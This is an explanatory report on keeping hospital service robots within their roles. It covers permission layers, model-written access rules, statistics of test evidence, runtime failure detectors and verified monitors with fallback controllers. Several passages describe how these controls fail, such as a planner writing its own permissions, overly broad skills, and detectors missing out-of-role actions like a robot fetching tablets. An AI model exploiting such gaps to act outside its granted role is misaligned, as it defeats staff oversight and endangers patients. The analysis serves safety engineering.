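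The CRAFT experiments, also in simulation, mainly tested how a robot can learn unstated local rules. If it puts a glass of water beside a laptop near the edge of a table and someone says "Not there", the person could be objecting to the glass being near the laptop or near the edge. In the most complete test, the robot pushed one of several objects and had to work out a hidden rule, such as always choosing the leftmost. It completed 96 of 120 jobs acceptably with the researchers' learning method and 94 with an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol.

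With the learning method, 108 of the 120 movements succeeded physically, and 12 went as planned but were still wrong. Recording only physical success would have missed these errors. But both planners worked under the same supervisor, so the experiment can't show how much the supervisor helped. The store for declared rules is only partly built, and the researchers did not evaluate an interface for human operators.

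### What ran on physical robots

Neither system has run on a physical robot. The closest hardware evidence comes from *LEASH*, whose planner can act only when a gate grants it a "lease" for one task, one action or one irreversible step, such as opening the gripper.

Five planners each attempted 13 tasks on a real robot arm, once with the gates and once without. Four of them caused or risked harm in two to five runs without the gates and in none with them. The fifth, Grok 4.7, did so in ten runs without the gates and five with them.

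These results concern harm more than authority. A robot that neatly fetched the nurse's tablets would have scored well on the benchmark. The gates also use a learned model to score each proposed action for safety, and allow it if the score exceeds a threshold. That makes sense for hazards nobody has listed, but a hospital's permissions are better checked with a simple lookup of badge, item and room, which gives the same answer every time.

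### The ARC proposal

A permission layer enforces a site's decisions about what a particular robot may do there, but someone has to make those decisions. *ARC*, a preprint that the company Wybe Labs released in September 2026, proposes a procedure for making them. The procedure has no legal standing, and the company reports no trial of it.

The proposal has three stages: safety tests of the AI model, an independent assessment of the complete robot, and a grant that authorizes one robot for one kind of task at one site. The site's operator and a named responsible person would issue the grant. That would fill a gap in the EU's task and movement clause, which doesn't specify who defines a robot's task. The hospital robot could be authorized to deliver meals on the second floor but not in the care home next door.

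In one of the proposal's examples, a care home resident tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should recognise that this is outside its authority, decline without upsetting the resident, call a nurse and record the exchange. The independent assessment would test for this behaviour, and a robot could not pass on its other abilities alone.

A new grant would be provisional. To earn more autonomy for a job like meal delivery, the robot would need at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved incident involving a near-miss or worse. Falling below the required standard would suspend the grant automatically, and any harm to a vulnerable person would revoke it. Robots that keep learning on site would have a lower ceiling on autonomy than robots with frozen weights. For clinical acts, a robot could be used only as an instrument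 under continuous staff supervision.

The hospital robot, working from six in the morning until ten at night, would complete 400 hours in 25 days and could have at most one intervention in that time. Passing would be weak evidence that the robot meets the limit. If interventions occur independently at a steady rate, a robot that needs three times as many as the limit allows would still pass about one time in five. Wybe Labs describes the thresholds as informed proposals that need revision as evidence arrives.

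The proposal also leaves open who may issue, suspend and audit the certificates. A hospital that has just bought a robot wants it to work, so it is not an ideal judge of whether the robot has qualified for more freedom.

### When a model writes its own permissions

Someone has to turn "deliver linen and meals to ward doors, and do not handle medicines" into rules that a permission layer can check. A language model can do this in seconds, but if the robot's own planning model does it, the same model both proposes actions and writes the rules for which actions are permitted.

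A language model can write a faulty access rule without any malicious intent. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a language model translate 372 access rules for ordinary software from English into code. With a single prompt, it handled 37.5% of the prohibitions correctly. A system that split the work into stages and checked each one raised this to 87.5%. At that rate, a hospital with 16 prohibitions should expect about two faulty ones.

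Errors in prohibitions are also hard to notice. People soon complain if the model leaves out permission to handle linen, but a missing ban on handling medicines has no visible effect until the robot picks some up.

Having a person approve the rules before they take effect works if that person understands them, but a ward manager who can improve a page of English may not spot an error in code. She would do better to review a list of test requests with their verdicts, such as "tablets, Ward C, requested by a nurse: refused", although a list can't cover every request.

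Approving requests individually has a different drawback. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for software agents, refers undeclared or dangerous requests to the user. On a ward at three in the morning, the user is the nurse who wants the tablets, so the hospital would have to send the request to someone else. That person might be asleep, or might approve everything after repeated calls.

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the language model only fills in a fixed template, which a conventional program turns into rules. This guarantees that a computer can process the rules, but the model can still fill in the template incorrectly. A template also can't express an exception that its designers didn't foresee, such as allowing sealed medicines during a lift failure if a pharmacist asks.

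Another approach lets the model tighten the rules but never loosen them. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a planner can add a restriction but can't remove one that a lower safety layer has set. CRAFT similarly bars learned proposals from relaxing a declared rule. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) describes a robot arm whose model writes and runs its own code in an isolated workspace, where it can't alter the software that enforces the motion limits. Because the model can't loosen rules, mistaken restrictions accumulate. A robot that misreads "Not there" as a ban on the whole table will avoid the table until a person corrects it.

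The hospital can also have the layer refuse every action that no rule permits. A forgotten ban on medicines does no damage by itself in that case, and the danger then comes from permissions that are too broad.

### When a permitted skill is too broad

In Qin and colleagues' example manifest, the skill "grasp_object" takes an object and a grip position as inputs and needs only the "manipulation" permission. If the hospital grants that permission so that the robot can lift linen, the robot can use the same skill to lift a pill cup, and a check on the skill's name would allow both.

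The remedy is to limit permissions to particular objects and places, so that the hospital permits "pick up a linen bag in the laundry" rather than "pick up object". The policy guard in Qin and colleagues' design can do this, and *Physical AI* (2026) proposes skill contracts that give the supervisor conditions to check as well as a name. But the layer then needs a way to identify the object. If it relies on the planner to identify the object on the trolley as a cup, the governed system is again supplying the evidence for its own permission.

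A separate sensor would be better. The laundry and kitchen could put electronic tags on their bags and trays, and the layer could block any pick-up without a valid tag. The robot would no longer need to recognise medicines in all their forms. However, staff would have to tag everything, and the robot would leave an untagged bag of clean sheets on the floor. Someone could also slip tablets into a tagged bag.

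Limiting a robot to narrow skills removes some of the appeal of a general robot model. The hospital would have to approve each new kind of object, even though the policy could probably handle it already. Limits on where the robot may work are less of a burden, since it can check its position against a map, but a limit that lets it reach the linen also lets it reach the medicine trolley parked alongside.

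Learned policies are the hardest case. *DynaHarness* can hand a whole step to π0.5 through a single skill that takes an instruction in words. The layer might approve "put the linen away", and the policy could then reach for the wrong drawer. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit policies that turn images directly into movement, which would need limits on the movements themselves. *LEASH* interrupts long skills for a fresh check, but only before the robot opens its gripper or pours. To keep the robot away from medicines, the hospital would need a check before the gripper closes.

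Even narrow permissions can combine to produce something the hospital would never have allowed. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted acts among the main unsolved problems for software agents, and robots have the same problem. The hospital robot may open the linen store with its badge and may wait in a doorway for someone to pass. If it does both, it can let a visitor into the store even though it had permission for each step.

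## What test runs can show about a learned robot

Filters and permission layers make mistakes, so a hospital that has installed them still needs to know how often its robot breaks a limit. The hospital can run the robot many times and count the violations, even though nobody can read the policy's weights. But runs without violations prove less than they seem to, especially about rare and serious failures.

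### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the hospital robot drives past an open ward door n times and never goes in. Let p be the chance that it goes in on any one pass. If the passes are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 299 clean passes, the bound is just under 1%. The true rate may be zero, but 299 passes can't rule out a rate slightly below 1%, and at that rate a robot making 200 passes a day would enter a ward nearly twice a day. If the robot goes in once during the test, the hospital needs 473 passes in total to support the same claim.

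For failures that can happen at any moment, the upper bound on the failure rate after T hours without a failure is 3/T per hour. Showing that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without one. Running nonstop, one robot would need 342 years and 1,000 robots would need 125 days.

Published robot tests are far smaller. According to *Physical AI*, which uses a slightly stricter convention than the one above, 20 successes in 20 trials support only the claim that the true success rate is at least 83.2%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs each task ten times per policy. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, ten runs leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 runs for claims about a single task.

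The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Trials that share a setup, an operator or one long session may succeed or fail together, so 299 passes of the same door on the same quiet morning are weaker evidence than 299 passes spread over a year. For claims about new objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) advises counting the objects instead of the trials. If the hospital shows the robot ten kinds of pill cup 30 times each and it never grabs one, the 300 clean trials count as only ten, and the robot might still grab up to about a quarter of the kinds of cup in use.

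### The failure rates that safety functions have to meet

ISO 13849, an international standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, from performance level a, the least reliable, to level e. The failure rates below come from Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*. The other two columns apply the 3/T rule to the highest rate each level allows.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Clean hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots working nonstop |
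|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 million | 42 days |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million | 125 days |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million | 3.4 years |

According to IBF Solutions, the older standards for industrial robots required level d for all safety-related control functions. The 2025 versions give each function its own default, such as c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop. These defaults are only a comparison for the hospital robot, because ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public from its industrial standard. A revised standard for service robots, which ISO lists as a final draft, is more likely to apply.

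Makers of safety functions calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the parts, rather than running 1,000 machines for 125 days. In Lundteigen's example, a switch on the door of a circular saw has a certified figure of 20 million operations, the point at which 10% of such switches have failed dangerously. If someone opens the door once a day, the average time to a dangerous failure is about 548,000 years. The engineer then adds the switch's failure rate to the rates for the function's other parts.

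Engineers can estimate a hardware system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts because identical parts, such as switches, wear out in much the same way. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and appear when some input triggers them. The same is true of a learned policy, which also has no parts with known failure rates, so the only way to estimate its failure rate is to run it.

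Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered systems that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. A delivery robot doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, but a maker with 30 prototypes would still have to run them all nonstop for more than 11 years without a failure to support level d.

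### A careful evaluation of robot policies

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute ran unusually careful trials to find out whether it helps to train a policy on many tasks before specialising it in one. The team compared policies trained on a single task with policies that had first learned from about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations.

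The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. They gave each policy 50 real trials per task and condition, or about 200 simulated ones. In real trials, the operator did not know which policy was in control. The robot tried every policy in random order on each starting arrangement of objects, and between tries the operator restored the arrangement by matching the camera picture to a reference image. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real trials, and their success rate differed from the recorded one by 2.3%.

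The team reports each success rate as a probability distribution, treating every possible rate as equally likely at first and then updating on the results. For a policy that succeeds in 25 of 50 trials, the 95% range is roughly 37% to 63%, so even 50 careful trials provide little evidence of whether a policy succeeds 45% or 55% of the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes the team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

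Across all tasks combined, the more broadly trained policies did better than the single-task policies, and their advantage was clearer under unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, they did better by a statistically significant margin on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed conditions such as lighting, colours and camera positions. Unexpectedly, one of the broadly trained policies left the robot motionless in 89 of 200 runs when told to turn a cup upside down under ordinary conditions, but did not do so under the changed ones.

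These test runs are good evidence about which training method works better, but much weaker evidence about whether a robot is safe to deploy, because the team aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The scoring also measured progress on the task, not whether the robot stayed within a role.

### The case against certifying a robot by testing

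The argument against relying on tests has three premises: trials cover only some situations, the robot will meet others in use, and each update produces a policy that nobody has tested. If all three are true, even a long test record without failures doesn't justify letting the robot work unsupervised.

Trials cover only some situations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists factors that can vary, such as camera angle, the wording of the instruction, table height and the starting positions of objects. Ten factors with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and a robot doing 200 runs a day would need about 295 days to try each one once. The paper's method, which picks the most informative trials as it goes, typically saves 20 to 40 trials out of 100. That helps a laboratory on a budget but does little to make testing every combination practical.

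Narrowing the robot's role helps more. If the hospital robot passes only 12 ward doors, the hospital can test each door open and closed, by day and by night. At 299 passes for each of these 48 combinations, the tests take 72 days. But a narrower role doesn't limit who walks down a public corridor or what a nurse leaves on a trolley. It also reduces testing only if something other than the policy keeps the robot in the corridor. Otherwise, the tests have to cover the places where the robot isn't supposed to be.

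Simulation can supply millions of runs, including ones that nobody would stage with real people, such as a patient collapsing in front of the robot. However, three million simulated runs without a failure only put a bound on the failure rate in that simulator. The TRI team tested three familiar tasks both in simulation and on a real robot, and expected better results in simulation. On two of the tasks, every policy did better on the real robot. For one of these, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator had probably ended the runs too early. The team could not explain the result for the other, putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table.

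Engineers can run the same trials in simulation and in the real world, then use the differences to correct the simulated results. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the two sets of results agree closely, and not at all when they are unrelated. Even with the largest reduction, three million hours of real trials would fall only to 2.25 million.

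For situations that nobody thought to test, a maker can release its robots in stages, much as California makes driverless cars cover a set distance with a safety driver before they go without one. Clean runs justify only a small increase at each stage. If every failure rate was equally likely before testing, a robot that has completed n runs without a failure has about an even chance of completing another n without one. After 6,000 clean runs, a month's work for one robot, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate still allows for three failures in the next 6,000. If the maker then puts 100 robots to work, the same bound allows for 300 failures in the following month. Staged release limits the harm a hidden fault can do before somebody notices it, but it doesn't show that the robots have no faults.

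Monitoring the whole fleet after release is the best of these replies, because a large fleet meets rare situations sooner than any test programme could. But patients and visitors are then present for the first failures. The robots also have to record the failures that matter, and a robot that doesn't recognise a medicine cup won't record that it picked one up.

Updates limit the evidence that even a large fleet can provide, because the count of operating hours starts again with each new version of the policy. If the maker replaces the policy every 30 days, 1,000 robots working nonstop collect 720,000 hours on each version. With no failures, that supports a failure rate of about four per million hours, which is good enough for level b but not for c or d.

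Even if a small update leaves most of a learned policy's behaviour unchanged, test hours from before the update seem unlikely to help show that its failure rate is very low, since retraining can shift behaviour that nobody meant to change. Butler and Finelli examined a similar use of earlier testing for ordinary software, where engineers fix each bug as it appears and predict the repaired program's reliability from the trend. The method didn't help for very low failure rates. In one program, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

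The maker can repeat a standard set of trials after each update, if it can afford to. The TRI team found after its evaluation that a coding error had mis-scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected policy performed about the same under ordinary conditions and better under changed ones. A robot maker is unlikely to repeat 1,800 trials for every monthly update, given that a well-funded laboratory wouldn't repeat them for a known error.

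Test runs can support modest claims about a learned robot much more easily than claims that its failures are very rare. A hospital can establish within days that its robot usually stops at a particular kind of door, but to establish by testing alone that a policy is as reliable as a safety function at level d, it would need access to a very large fleet running the same version for months.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations while the robot runs

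If tests can't cover every situation, the robot could check during use whether it has left the conditions it was trained on, and stop or call for help if it has. Several groups have built detectors that make this check for VLA models.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals. One is the distance between the network's current internal state and the states its training data produced, adjusted for how much each part of that state normally varies. The other is consistency between successive chunks of actions, which usually overlap in time. If one chunk moves the arm left and the next moves it right at the same instant, something is probably wrong.

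A general-purpose model is supposed to handle some tasks it has never seen, so an unfamiliar situation doesn't always mean the robot is failing. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) therefore learns from both successful and failed runs. At each step, a small network computes a failure score from the VLA model's internal state. *SAFE* sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the scores from a set of successful runs to find a threshold that at most a chosen share of such runs, say 10%, would cross. If later successful runs resemble the recorded ones, no more than about 10% of them will cause a false alarm.

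*SAFE* compares failure detectors by the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Averaged over four simulated tests, a simple distance measure achieved 80.3% on familiar tasks and 67.5% on new ones. Of the two SAFE versions, the one that did better on new tasks achieved 81.4% on familiar tasks and 78.0% on new ones. Learning from failures clearly helps on new tasks, but the detector still gives the successful run the higher score in more than one in five pairs of those runs.

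The promise about false alarms also weakens when the robot's surroundings change, which is when it needs the detector most. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. On a real arm running the model π0, this raised the detector's average F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector catches more failures and falls as it raises more false alarms. But a detector that announced failure on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With a related model, π0-FAST, the *SAFECAST* detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms.

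A limit on false alarms does not limit missed failures, so *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets its alarm threshold to meet both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures detected before they happen. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every experimental run where the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for other detectors. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs. That is far better than the 0% to 21% for the other detectors, but the guarantee is still weak in new conditions, where it may fail more than half the time.

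Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose two of the hospital robot's 200 daily runs fail, and the detector catches 90% of failures but also gives false alarms on 10% of good runs. It will raise about 22 alarms a day, about 20 of them false, and staff will soon stop hurrying to respond.

These detectors are also poorly suited to checking whether the robot stays within its role. They learn to recognize failed tasks, and a robot that smoothly carries tablets to room 12 is succeeding at its task, even if the task is outside its role. The robot's maker could label such runs as failures and train on them, but it would first have to collect some. A distance measure might do better at an open ward door, because every door in the 400 recorded deliveries was closed, but it might equally raise the alarm at something new and harmless, such as a Christmas tree.

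### What 271 million miles establish

Waymo's driverless cars have a far larger record than any robot arm. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower. Over the same distance, that is about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,020 for human drivers. Chance could plausibly shift a count of 180 by some 15% either way, which is too little to explain the difference.

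With a sample this large, the choice of benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off show an 82% reduction without any correction, which suggests the main result is sound.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The exception was Austin, where the cars' rate was higher than human drivers'.

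There is much less evidence about rarer outcomes. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted from the benchmark, which is still a convincing difference. But Waymo says that even 271 million miles of driving isn't enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes alone.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, so the record describes the service since it began rather than the version on the road today. The company relies on a separate safety case for each new release.

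None of these figures measures whether the cars stay within their limits. Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo vehicle, and the headline figure counts only crashes with injuries. The closed-lane incidents that led California to bar the cars from freeways caused no collisions, so neither count would include them. The Verge Today describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the crash data that companies must report.

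Mileage also doesn't show how often a robot enters an off-limits area when it encounters one. To show that a car enters fewer than 1% of the closed lanes it encounters, Waymo would need about 299 encounters with no entries. Millions of miles on open roads would add nothing to that count. To test its robot at open ward doors, the hospital would likewise have to log each time the robot passes one, or prop some doors open and send the robot past them.

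At 200 passes a day, the robot completes the first 299 passes in a day and a half. Showing that it would enter a ward less than once a year takes about 219,000 passes without an entry, or three years, and the hospital would have to start again after every update.

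## What mathematical proof can show about a learned robot

After its robot has passed an open ward door 299 times without entering, the hospital still can't rule out that it would enter on almost 1% of passes. A proof could rule this out, because it covers every situation in a stated set, including those nobody has tested. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers can do this for a neural network if the network is small and someone can write the limit as a formula. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is far too large, and many of the hospital's limits can't be written as formulas.

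### What a verifier proves

A network N turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into an output N(x). Whoever wants the proof supplies a set P of inputs and a set Q of forbidden outputs. As Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, explain, the verifier then determines whether this statement is true:

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

The verifier checks whether any input in P leads to an output in Q. If it finds one, the network breaks the limit. If it proves that none exists, the network keeps the limit for every input in P, even if there are infinitely many. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

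Some robotics researchers use the word "verifier" more loosely. In *Do What You Say* (2025), the verifier is GPT-4o, which uses images of a simulated outcome to assess whether the robot achieved its subtask. This assessment can help a robot choose between plans, but it isn't a proof, because GPT-4o can misinterpret an image.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets the hospital robot's speed v from its distance d to a ward doorway, in metres:

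h₁ = max(0, d)
h₂ = max(0, d − 1)
v = h₁ − h₂

The robot drives at 1 m/s until it is a metre from the doorway, then slows in proportion to the remaining distance. The hospital wants a proof that the robot's speed never exceeds 1 m/s within two metres of the doorway.

The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each number with a range. If d is between 0 and 1, then h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is 0. So v is between 0 and 1, which proves the limit for the last metre.

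If d is between 1 and 2, then h₁ is between 1 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. These ranges allow v to be as high as 2 − 0 = 2, so the proof fails, even though the true speed is 1 m/s throughout. The bound is too high because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and these occur at different distances.

One remedy is to split the range. With ten pieces of 10 centimetres each, the bound falls to 1.1 m/s. The other is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Between 1 and 2 metres, h₂ is d − 1, so v = d − (d − 1) = 1, and the proof succeeds. The tool α,β-CROWN uses both. It won the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

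### Why the bounds loosen

The formula method worked because d − 1 was never negative in that range. If it could be negative or positive, the verifier would have to approximate h₂ or treat the two cases separately. With 30 such units, there can be more than a billion combinations of cases. Good tools rule out most of them without checking each one, but the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

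Approximation errors also grow from layer to layer. For example, a layer might only rotate a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, as if they were coordinates on a map. The rotation tilts the box of possible values without changing its size, but interval bounds can only describe an upright box, and the upright box that encloses the tilted one is about 1.4 times as wide. After 20 such layers, the bounds are 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

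A robot adds another source of error, because each action changes the next input. Suppose the tiny network sets a new speed every tenth of a second, and the robot starts between 40 and 50 centimetres from the doorway. It covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, so it never reaches the doorway. Interval bounds combine the nearest starting point with the highest speed, although the robot only moves that fast from the farthest point. After one step, they place the robot between 35 and 46 centimetres away, but the true range is 36 to 45.

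The true range shrinks by 10% per step, while the calculated range grows by 10%. After eleven steps, the robot is actually 13 to 16 centimetres from the doorway, but the calculated range now includes positions past it.

Better methods postpone this problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on networks that control a simulated machine over many steps. In one test, a simple robot had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal region within six seconds, starting from anywhere in a small square. Its controller had two hidden layers of 64 units. The tool CORA took almost seven minutes to prove that this controller would succeed, but only 2.3 seconds for a second controller trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Training can therefore make a network much easier to verify.

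Other tests went less well. In a spacecraft docking test, the simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states CORA computed "explodes over time", and no tool verified the full problem. Another test was to balance a pole on a cart with 50 control steps per second, the rate at which most π0.7 robots run. CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each range of starting positions, speeds and angles to 40% of its original size. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the bounds looser.

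None of the controllers in the 2026 competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools gave essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, although one was several times faster on some problems.

### The distance to a VLA model

Verifiers can attempt much larger networks when they only have to check a single forward pass. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2025 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The robot model π0.7 has about five billion parameters, roughly 36 times as many.

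That ratio understates the gap. The organisers included the classifier as a challenge, which means proofs don't reliably succeed on networks of its size. The questions about it were also limited to whether slight changes to some pixels of a given picture could change the network's label. Transformers, the type of network behind current VLA models, are harder to verify. A benchmark devoted to them used networks of two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters. π0.7 is about 70,000 times larger, and it outputs a stretch of movement rather than a label.

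The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) finds that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple kind. Corsi and colleagues say that vision-language-action (VLA) models are "far beyond the reach" of existing verifiers.

Verifiers can have bugs too. VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. One of its benchmarks consists entirely of false claims with well-hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports any of them as proven probably has a bug.

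### The specification problem

Even a verifier that could handle five billion parameters would not prove that the hospital's robot obeys the rule "Do not enter a patient's room". The argument has three premises.

A verifier can't start a proof until someone states the limit formally, as P and Q. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes the same requirement for ordinary software, where someone must first write down how the program should behave.

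The statement must also use quantities that the network or a trusted sensor can supply. The policy receives pixels, joint positions and an instruction, and none of these is labelled "patient's room". For a proof about the policy, P would have to be the set of all camera images in which the robot is about to enter a patient's room, and Q the set of commands that move it into the room.

The last premise is that nobody has a complete definition, in terms of pixels, of a patient's room or a person. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. P would have to include pictures of a ward at night or half hidden by a trolley, and exclude pictures of a storeroom with a spare bed. A definition of a person would have to cover a patient asleep under a blanket. Listing more examples like these would not produce a definition.

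If all three premises hold, a proof about the network alone can't show that the robot follows the rule. It could show something weaker, for example that the robot still stops if the pixels in one of the recorded pictures of a ward door change slightly.

Some researchers avoid the last premise by using a second network in place of the camera. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A generator network produces the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks the generator and the controller as one network, so the specification can refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixels.

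A hospital could train a generator to draw its second-floor corridor in the same way, but the proof would cover only pictures that the generator can draw. If it never draws a door propped open with a wheelchair, the proof doesn't cover that situation. The generator is a learned approximation of the missing definition, and somebody would have to show that the approximation is complete.

A better solution is to use trusted sensors. The hospital can mark its patient rooms on a floor plan and define the rule in a few lines, using the robot's measured position. The proof must then cover software that reads this position, because a policy driven by camera images has no dependable link between pixels and the map. The map can also be wrong. If the hospital puts two beds in the day room during a flu outbreak and nobody updates the plan, the robot can drive in among the patients without breaking the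 rule used in the proof.

### Proving a monitor instead

The main response to the specification problem is to leave the policy unproved and verify two simpler programs around it. A monitor reads trusted sensors and checks each command from the policy. If a command could put the robot in a state where it can no longer avoid breaking a limit, a fallback controller takes over. This limits what the policy can do, as a safety filter with a barrier function does, but the fallback has only one job, such as braking, which keeps the proof short.

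For the doorway, the monitor can use the margin from reachability analysis, V = d − v²/2a, where a is the braking rate. It calculates what V would be at the end of the next control period if the robot carried out the policy's command. It allows the command only if the result is zero or more. The proof has four steps:

1. The robot starts with V ≥ 0.
2. If the monitor allows a command, V is still at least 0 afterwards, because that was the condition for allowing it.
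3. If the monitor refuses, the robot brakes. Every centimetre it travels then shortens its stopping distance by a centimetre, so V does not change.
4. V therefore never falls below 0. Since v²/2a can't be negative, d never falls below 0 either, and the robot stays out of the ward.

Suppose the robot can brake at 1 m/s² and receives a command every 0.05 seconds. It is 60 centimetres from the doorway and moving at 1 m/s, so V is 10 centimetres. If the policy's next command is to hold that speed, V will fall to 5 centimetres, so the monitor allows the command. If the command is instead to accelerate at 1 m/s², V will fall to −0.25 centimetres, so the monitor blocks the command and the robot brakes.

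This proof does not depend on the policy's weights, so it holds even for a policy with five billion parameters. The maker can replace the policy every month without repeating the proof, as long as the monitor, the brakes and the floor plan stay the same. This is a large advantage over testing, where the count of hours without a failure starts again with each version.

### What the proof still assumes

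The proof is about d, v and a, so it applies to the hospital's robot only if these values match the real ones. If the measured distance can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the monitor has to keep V above 10 centimetres instead of above 0. But no reasonable margin can make up for the error if the robot mistakes one corridor for another.

The braking rate comes from a model of the robot, and that model must match the real brakes, as it must for a safety filter. The monitor must also finish each calculation on time, and no other software may send commands to the motors.

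The fallback also needs a safe state that the robot can always reach. For a wheeled robot in a wide corridor, standing still usually qualifies. A robot in front of a fire exit would need a fallback that drives it to the nearest alcove, and a two-legged robot would need one that lowers it to the floor. These programs would be longer, and their proofs would need a more detailed model of the robot and the building.

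A monitor can't check some parts of the robot's role because no sensor measures them. It can check position, speed, the time of day, and whether the fire alarm is sounding, but not whether a cup contains tablets or custard. A force sensor in the arm registers contact, but it gives much the same reading for a patient's shoulder as for a padded chair. If the linen had electronic tags, the monitor could check what the robot picks up, but the proof would be about the tags, not the linen itself.

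### Verifying a small part of the policy

If a monitor intervenes often, the robot becomes slow or useless, so Corsi and colleagues split the policy in two. A large model processes the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units then uses that list and readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances, to choose the action.

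The verifier checks only the small network, but it does so for every list that the large model could send, so the result holds even if the large model's interpretation of the scene is completely wrong. For inputs that the verifier can't certify, a runtime check replaces any unsafe action.

In a simulated indoor test with a small VLA model, the verifier certified 91.2% of the possible inputs in 45 minutes. With the runtime check, the violation rate fell from 2.7% to zero, but the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a physical robot with a different large model, the collision rate was 27.8% without the check. There were no collisions in 18 runs with it, although that result is compatible with a true collision rate of 15%.

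"Certified" means less here than in the proof about the doorway. The method guarantees, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs are unsafe. That percentage counts all possible inputs equally, but a robot meets some more often than others. If it spent all its time spread evenly over 1% of possible inputs, the guarantee would allow violations in up to about 46% of steps. The test results were far better than that, but the method doesn't guarantee them.

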